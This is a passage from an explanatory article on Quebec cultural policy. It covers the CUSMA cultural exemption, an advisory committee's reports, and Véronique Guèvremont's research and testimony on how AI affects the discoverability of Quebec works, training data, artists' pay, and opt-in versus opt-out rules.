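The CRTC also issued a discoverability policy in May, but Beaudoin and colleagues found that it relied on principles and expectations, without binding duties or penalties. They concluded that Quebec should fill the gap Ottawa was leaving. Their account is detailed, though the committee had favoured greater autonomy for Quebec from the start. In 2024 it said it would have been inclined to recommend challenging the federal law in court if the matter had been less urgent and a negotiated agreement less attractive. It feared that the delay would help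 the platforms.

The committee blamed economic and trade pressure for Ottawa's policy reversals, including its June 2025 decision to drop a tax on digital services. Quebec's own regulations would face the same pressure, and Quebec does not control Canada's trade negotiations.

### The cultural exemption and the trade talks

Quebec's main protection in trade law is the cultural exemption in article 32.6 of the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement. The agreement forbids a member from treating another member's digital products less favourably than its own. With narrow exceptions, the exemption frees Canadian measures concerning cultural industries from this rule and the agreement's other rules. But the United States may respond with measures "of equivalent commercial effect", and these need not target culture. For example, if a Quebec rule cost American streaming services $50 million a year,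 the United States could impose duties costing Canadian lumber producers the same amount.

The exemption clause, the subject of Guèvremont's 2019 article, may not cover everything the Quebec act regulates. The agreement's definition of cultural industries includes the distribution of films and music, which fits a streaming service fairly well, but it does not mention television manufacturers, which the act also regulates. In 2024 the committee recommended keeping the exemption in all of Canada's trade agreements and rewriting it to suit digital trade.

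Quebec's definition of French-language content could also affect a trade dispute. A rule based only on language treats a film from Paris the same as one from Montreal. In 2026 the committee suggested adding criteria such as the creators' origin and the place of production, partly because AI can now dub works and generate voices and accents. These criteria would help distinguish French-language creation from machine translation, but favouring local production would look more like the protectionism Canada was found to have practised in the magazine case.

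The exemption does not apply at the WTO. In April 2019, Guèvremont's Chair made a submission to Global Affairs Canada, the federal foreign and trade ministry, about the WTO's e-commerce negotiations. A new WTO rule against favouring domestic digital products could have restricted measures like Quebec's unless it included an exception. Guèvremont's parliamentary testimony in October 2025 was about AI.

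American technology companies are watching the Quebec act. *Trade Implications of Quebec's Cultural Sovereignty Streaming Act Bill 109* (2025), published by the industry's trade association CCIA, stressed how many services and devices the bill covered and noted that it might conflict with the CRTC's powers. In June 2026 the committee urged Ottawa not to weaken the exemption when it renegotiated the North American agreement. It also wanted Quebec to have access to all relevant information and to appoint its own representatives to the talks, and said these conditions were not being met.

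French-language content has since become part of the trade dispute. Geist describes a breakdown in talks between Canada and the United States. Prime Minister Mark Carney pointed to American demands concerning culture and French, and Canada's ambassador in Washington, Mark Wiseman, confirmed that the dispute included how much French-language content American streaming services carry. The United States denied that French was a concern. Geist expects Ottawa to join Washington in opposing the Quebec law. If he is right, Quebec would be defending its law against the federal government, which negotiates on its behalf. The renegotiation and the future of the exemption remain unsettled.

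### The second report

The committee delivered its second report on 17 June 2026. In 30 recommendations, it advised Quebec to use its own powers more fully, defend its interests within Canada and build alliances abroad. The international recommendations include continued support for the additional protocol to the 2005 Convention. The federal government had expressed reservations about the protocol in February 2025.

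In Quebec, the committee wanted permanent monitoring of how present, visible and discoverable the province's works are online. This would go further than the act's three-yearly report by combining the work of the new bureau, the French-language commissioner and Quebec's statistics institute. The need is clearest for young people. Children aged 2 to 11 spend only 0.6 per cent of their streaming time on Quebec platforms, and those aged 12 to 17 spend 0.3 per cent. These figures do not count Quebec works watched on foreign platforms, which better monitoring could reveal. Without measurements from before the regulations take effect, it will also be hard to tell whether they worked.

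The committee asked for Indigenous works to be monitored as well. In 2024 it had recommended that the government agree with First Nations and Inuit on an Indigenous part of the strategy. Two years later it found little sign that a structured process had begun.

The largest change concerned AI, which had appeared only in the last three recommendations of the 2024 report. The committee warned that a strategy based mainly on discoverability could become insufficient or even partly obsolete, as people turn to chatbots to find cultural works and AI-generated material competes with human work. This was a striking concession, since the discoverability law had passed only six months earlier. The act may be broad enough to adapt, because the government can extend it to other services that give access to cultural content, but it was designed around catalogues and recommendations.

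The committee therefore proposed a Quebec strategy on culture and AI. It would draw on the province's powers over culture, language, education, private law and consumer protection, and update a cultural policy adopted in 2018. Copyright is a federal matter, so Quebec can only press Ottawa to keep requiring rights holders' permission before their works are used to train AI models. The proposal covers the strategy's aims in more detail than the rules it should contain.

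Finally, the committee asked all of Quebec's political parties to commit to a summit on the future of Quebec culture within a year of the next general election, which was due in October 2026. Télé-Québec, the province's public broadcaster, was already considering a national summit on culture and AI for 2027, and the committee wanted the premier and the culture minister to strongly support that summit. Whether the government has acted on any of the 30 recommendations since June is unconfirmed.

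## Research and public positions on artificial intelligence at OBVIA

Before the advisory committee turned to AI in June 2026, Guèvremont had co-edited a book on the subject, testified about it in Parliament and co-written a report on it for Quebec's culture ministry. Much of this work is connected with OBVIA, which holds public events and publishes research, including an annual review of what researchers know about the social effects of AI. She and Colette Brin, a communication professor at Laval who directs the Centre d'études sur les médias, lead OBVIA's research axis on arts, media and cultural diversity. According to OBVIA, the axis covers interactive art, the spread of news and false news, and how AI can help or hinder cultural diversity.

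Guèvremont covers culture and Brin covers journalism. When a member of Parliament asked Guèvremont in 2025 whether AI might turn out well for journalism, she said Brin was the one qualified to answer.

It isn't clear when Guèvremont took on the role. The axis held its first annual seminar in April 2022, but OBVIA's listing does not name its leaders at the time. An undated Université Laval profile lists her as leader of the axis. *Enjeux de l'intelligence artificielle pour les milieux de la culture* (Guèvremont and Brin, 2026) lists the two as co-leads without a starting date. It also lists Guèvremont, again without a date, as scientific co-director for innovation and societal implications at IVADO. IVADO (2026) describes itself as a consortium for AI research, training and knowledge sharing, led by Université de Montréal with support from Laval and three other institutions.

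### The 2024 book and the public dialogues

*Intelligence artificielle, culture et médias*, which Guèvremont and Brin edited for Presses de l'Université Laval in 2024, is a collection by specialists from several fields. One chapter is about robots and AI on stage in contemporary European theatre. Another, by the legal scholar Alexandra Bensamoun, is about how the law should classify AI-generated works. Martin Champoux, a Bloc Québécois MP, cited that chapter in 2025 when he asked Guèvremont how copyright should treat works made partly by a person and partly by AI. She said she had no precise answer and would rather Bensamoun were there to give one. Her own arguments about AI start from cultural rights and the 2005 Convention, and copyright is only one part of them. Université Laval says a second volume of the collection is in preparation.

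OBVIA has also organised public dialogues on culture and AI. With IVADO and Mila, a Montreal AI institute, it held a panel called "Rethinking Culture in the Age of AI", moderated by Brian Myles of the newspaper *Le Devoir*. A later dialogue dealt with AI and linguistic diversity. In 2025 Guèvremont's Chair and CDCE ran lunchtime talks, one in partnership with OBVIA, on subjects such as Indigenous views of the Convention. Guèvremont's parliamentary testimony is a much better guide to her views than OBVIA's listings, which give the themes but not the conclusions or her part in the discussions.

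### From training data to artists' pay

On 29 October 2025 Guèvremont appeared before the House of Commons heritage committee, which was studying how AI affects the creative industries. She began by saying that she fully recognised AI's potential to support creativity, then spent the rest of her five minutes setting out its harms (Comité permanent du patrimoine canadien, *Témoignages*, 2025, official French transcript).

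Guèvremont argues that English-language and Western works are over-represented in the data used to train AI models. A model learns what is statistically typical of its data, so in her account it reinforces the most common styles and neglects unusual or marginal ones. If, for example, 95 of every 100 songs in the data were in English and one was in Innu, a user who asked for a song about winter would probably get something close to English-language pop. A model trained on almost no works by Indigenous artists is also a poor tool for them to use in making new ones.

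Guèvremont later put this more strongly, saying that a system left to generate works alone would necessarily produce similar ones because it runs on calculations and probabilities. That goes too far, since such a system can also pick less likely options and users can ask for rare styles. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the results converge. Guèvremont and Brin cite studies of image generators in which people without artistic training soon got results that resembled each other, while trained artists could get past that point.

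Guèvremont also argued that synthetic works are quick and cheap to make, and that if enough of them reach the platforms, human works become harder to find. She quoted a 2024 resolution in which the European Parliament warned that the growing number of tracks flooding streaming services could worsen existing imbalances in discoverability. When human works are harder to find, people have less access to their own culture and artists have more trouble reaching an audience, which she treated as a restriction on artistic freedom.

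AI also reduces artists' pay. Developers generally train their models on existing works without paying for them, and the models' output then competes with the people who made those works. Guèvremont added that some platforms invest in AI-generated material and promote it to reduce the royalties they owe.

She based the claim about unpaid authors on human rights law, citing article 15(1)(c) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights and article 27(1) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The second reference is wrong, at least in the transcript. Article 27(2) protects authors' moral and material interests, while article 27(1) protects everyone's right to take part in cultural life. Her argument relies on both rights, so the error barely weakens it, but the two rights can conflict because giving authors more control may reduce public access. The transcript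 also dates the Convention's digital guidelines to 2015 instead of 2017.

Guèvremont told the committee that ethical and legal frameworks for AI mostly ignore the diversity of cultural expressions. She made an exception for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which has a policy area on culture and calls for states to examine and address the effects of AI systems on it. She rates the recommendation more highly than IFCCD does, but it is not binding on Canada.

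### The figures on music and income

Guèvremont testified that AI generates more than 10 per cent of the tracks published daily on some music platforms. She named no source, but the number is close to one the streaming service Deezer gave for January 2025, and it was well out of date by October. Guèvremont and Brin report Deezer's later figures, which count only tracks made entirely by AI.

| Date | Synthetic tracks a day on Deezer | Share of daily uploads |
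|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | not given | 10% |
| April 2025 | more than 20,000 | about 18% |
| September 2025 | about 30,000 | 28% |
| April 2026 | about 75,000 | nearly half |

In a talk at Laval on 31 March 2026, Guèvremont gave figures of about 50,000 tracks a day and 35 per cent of the music added to platforms such as Spotify and Deezer.

Growth in uploads is a poor measure of what people listen to. Deezer estimated that up to 70 per cent of the plays of synthetic tracks come from bots, which fraudsters use to inflate the counts and collect royalties. It labels the tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations and excludes them from payment. Its figures imply that uploads of other music stayed at very roughly 75,000 to 90,000 tracks a day between April 2025 and April 2026, so synthetic music seems so far to have mostly added to human music. Any crowding out would show in what people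 hear, which none of these numbers measure.

Publishing is a clearer case of crowding out. At a summit on AI and culture in Banff in March 2026, the legal director of Quebec's book publishers' association said that Québec Amérique used to receive about 3,000 manuscripts a year but received 10,000 in 2025, many of them generated by AI. Sorting these manuscripts leaves less time for the ones people wrote. The figures cover only one publisher, however, and the account does not include the number of AI-generated manuscripts.

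Guèvremont cited a forecast from a 2024 study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, that creators could lose nearly a quarter of their income by 2028 as AI-generated works replace human ones. CISAC has a stake in the debate because its members collect royalties for creators. Guèvremont and Brin recommend a dedicated study of how AI is changing artists' working lives, which would give Quebec its own evidence.

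### The rules Guèvremont proposed

Canada has no equivalent of the European Union's AI regulation, and Guèvremont thought it should start with a general legal framework that also covers the use of protected works. She raised the possibility of a further law on AI in the cultural industries, because general frameworks lack the detail to deal with risks particular to culture.

The main choice on training data is between opt-out and opt-in rules. Under an opt-out rule, which European law uses, developers may train on a work unless the rights holder objects, while an opt-in rule requires them to get the rights holder's agreement first. Guèvremont reported that artists and cultural professionals are very critical of opt-out and prefer opt-in. She herself objected that artists who opt out have almost no way to check that developers have stopped using their work, because developers disclose so little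 about their data. She wanted the law to require disclosure, though she admitted that this is also a huge challenge.

Lack of disclosure is just as much a problem under opt-in, since artists who never agreed cannot check whether their work was used either. But under opt-in, an artist's silence means refusal instead of consent. At the same hearing, Chip Sutherland, an entertainment lawyer who manages the singer Feist, argued for opt-in by comparison, saying that nobody should need a notice on the door to stop a stranger from walking in, taking a beer and watching the baseball game.

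Guèvremont proposed that platforms' recommendation software, which mostly suggests works similar to those a person already liked, should also make people curious about other kinds of works. She saw the Online Streaming Act and Quebec's discoverability bill, then before the National Assembly, as first steps in that direction.

She also called for labels on AI-generated works. Labels could matter a great deal, because 97 per cent of listeners in a November 2025 Deezer and Ipsos survey, which she cited at Laval, could not tell synthetic music from human music. But labels can also hurt artists who use AI legitimately. Guèvremont and Brin mention research suggesting that a label may lower people's opinion of a work. One of their interviewees described a system of badges that would show degrees of AI use instead of a yes or no.

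Her proposal that automatically created works should not count as "Canadian content", the status that broadcasting rules use to favour domestic productions, would also be difficult to apply, because many works will fall between the automatically created and the human-made. A song generated from one typed request is clearly automatically created. The film *The Brutalist*, whose editor used an AI tool to correct some vowels in the actors' Hungarian, would presumably still count as human-made. It is unconfirmed whether the CRTC has since adopted such a rule.

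### Geist's objections

Michael Geist, who testified at the same hearing, saw homogenisation somewhat differently. He said that streaming services offer unprecedented variety and that the problem is finding things. Guèvremont had said that homogenisation began long before AI, with the global reach of countries such as the United States, and that recommendation software can amplify it. She did not claim that catalogues had shrunk. Both of them could be right, since a catalogue can grow while most people hear a narrower part of it.

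Guèvremont and Brin cite a UNESCO figure that the most popular 1 per cent of creators on TikTok and Instagram get 90 per cent of the visibility. That is extreme concentration, but without a comparison with radio or record shops, it does not show that things have become worse. Several years of data on what people watch and hear could settle the question. Quebec's discoverability act could help, because it lets the minister demand consumption data from platforms.

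Geist's objection to payment rules is harder for Guèvremont to answer. He argued that if Canada makes Canadian works more expensive to use, developers may leave them out, and Canadian culture will be less present in what AI systems produce. Even then, the payments would be modest, because most of these works have small audiences and add little to a very large model. He compared the possible exclusion of Canadian works to Meta's blocking of Canadian news. Another witness, Nikita Roy of Newsroom Robots Lab, said that ChatGPT no longer showed news from the major Canadian publishers that were suing OpenAI, and that it used other sources to answer questions about Canada. Her example concerns access to news, not training, but it shows that a dispute over rights can end with Canadian content being excluded.

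Guèvremont wants training data to be more diverse, but she also takes seriously artists' wish to decide whether developers may use their work. These aims conflict because each Quebec artist who refuses makes the data slightly less diverse. Sutherland saw no problem with refusals, since leaving out a singer such as Feist hardly affects a model. The effect is larger when most artists from a small culture refuse. Collective licences could reduce the conflict by letting one organisation negotiate for thousands of artists, and Sutherland expected the music industry to arrange this as it had for streaming. Researchers could test Geist's prediction by comparing how well models handle the cultures of countries with and without mandatory payment.

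Geist thought opt-out was the right model but was poorly implemented. Many AI companies rely on robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should not access. Geist wanted site owners to be able to allow their pages in search results but refuse their use as training data. He also considered disclosure a minimum condition, because opting out only works if people can find out whether a model contains their work.

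He and Guèvremont therefore agree that developers must first disclose their training data. Auditors could then sample works whose owners had opted out and check whether they still appear in later training sets. Auditing cannot settle whether silence should count as consent. Geist and Sutherland disagreed about this because they start from different ideas of what training is. Sutherland called it theft to use works without permission or payment. Geist rejected the word, saying that developers are interested in the underlying data and do not republish the works, and that musicians have always learned from one another.

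### The May 2026 report

Guèvremont and Brin produced their report on AI in Quebec's cultural and news sectors through OBVIA, with funding from the culture ministry and Quebec's research fund. They reviewed the literature and drew on 57 interviews, 33 about culture and 24 about the media. Ten interviewees were academics, and the rest were mostly artists, managers and representatives of organisations. The report dates the first literature review to summer and autumn 2025, after the interviews that were supposed to follow it. Elsewhere it gives 2024 as the start of the study, which is probably right.

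Interviews like these can show what worries people and why, but not how common a view is. The people interviewed about culture included members of CDCE, which campaigns for stronger protection. The categories of interviewees do not include AI developers or streaming services.

The interviews give a more mixed picture than the testimony. People in the cultural sector were enthusiastic and curious as well as concerned, and those who used AI most tended to worry least about its effect on their own work. Musicians reported the strongest effects and people in the performing arts the weakest. Film-makers outside Montreal could benefit, because AI can generate sets and crowds that used to require the city's large studios. But the best tools are expensive for small organisations. Guèvremont and Brin put the price of the top version of ChatGPT at about US$200 a month.

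They found that dubbing and translation are among the trades most exposed to AI, and many actors rely on dubbing for an essential part of their income. AI also takes over simple tasks that beginners used to do, such as assisting and preparatory work. This may save an organisation money now but leave it with nobody trained in the trade in ten years.

Newsrooms were cautious about AI. Some used it to read articles aloud or summarise them, but the newspaper *La Presse* forbids its staff to enter confidential information into AI tools, and another outlet blocks ChatGPT. Journalists worried that a source's name might lose its legal protection if entered into such a tool. They agreed that outlets should label AI-generated content, as the Quebec Press Council has recommended since 2024. Several feared that a strict rule would lead colleagues to use AI without admitting it. Small and community outlets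 often lacked the money and skills to use AI.

The report ends with 22 recommendations, 15 for culture and seven for the media. Many call for training, support or further study. The firmer ones include Quebec transparency standards for AI developers, independent audits of algorithms and a code of practice for identifying works made entirely by AI. Guèvremont and Brin also want Quebec to build its own datasets and local AI models, partly to counter the homogenising tendency of large models. At the hearing, Geist had similarly argued for public AI systems that reflect Canadian values.

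The second recommendation, that Quebec promote opt-out, is surprising because seven months earlier Guèvremont had told Parliament that the cultural sector preferred opt-in and that artists could hardly verify an opt-out. One of the report's interviewees also said that nobody can make a model unlearn what it has learned. If so, withdrawing a work from a dataset would protect it only from future training. A month after the report came out, Guèvremont signed the advisory committee's call to keep requiring permission before training. She and Brin do not explain why they recommended opt-out. They may have meant it as a minimum for works that developers already use, but as written the recommendation is closer to Geist's position than to the one Guèvremont described at the hearing.
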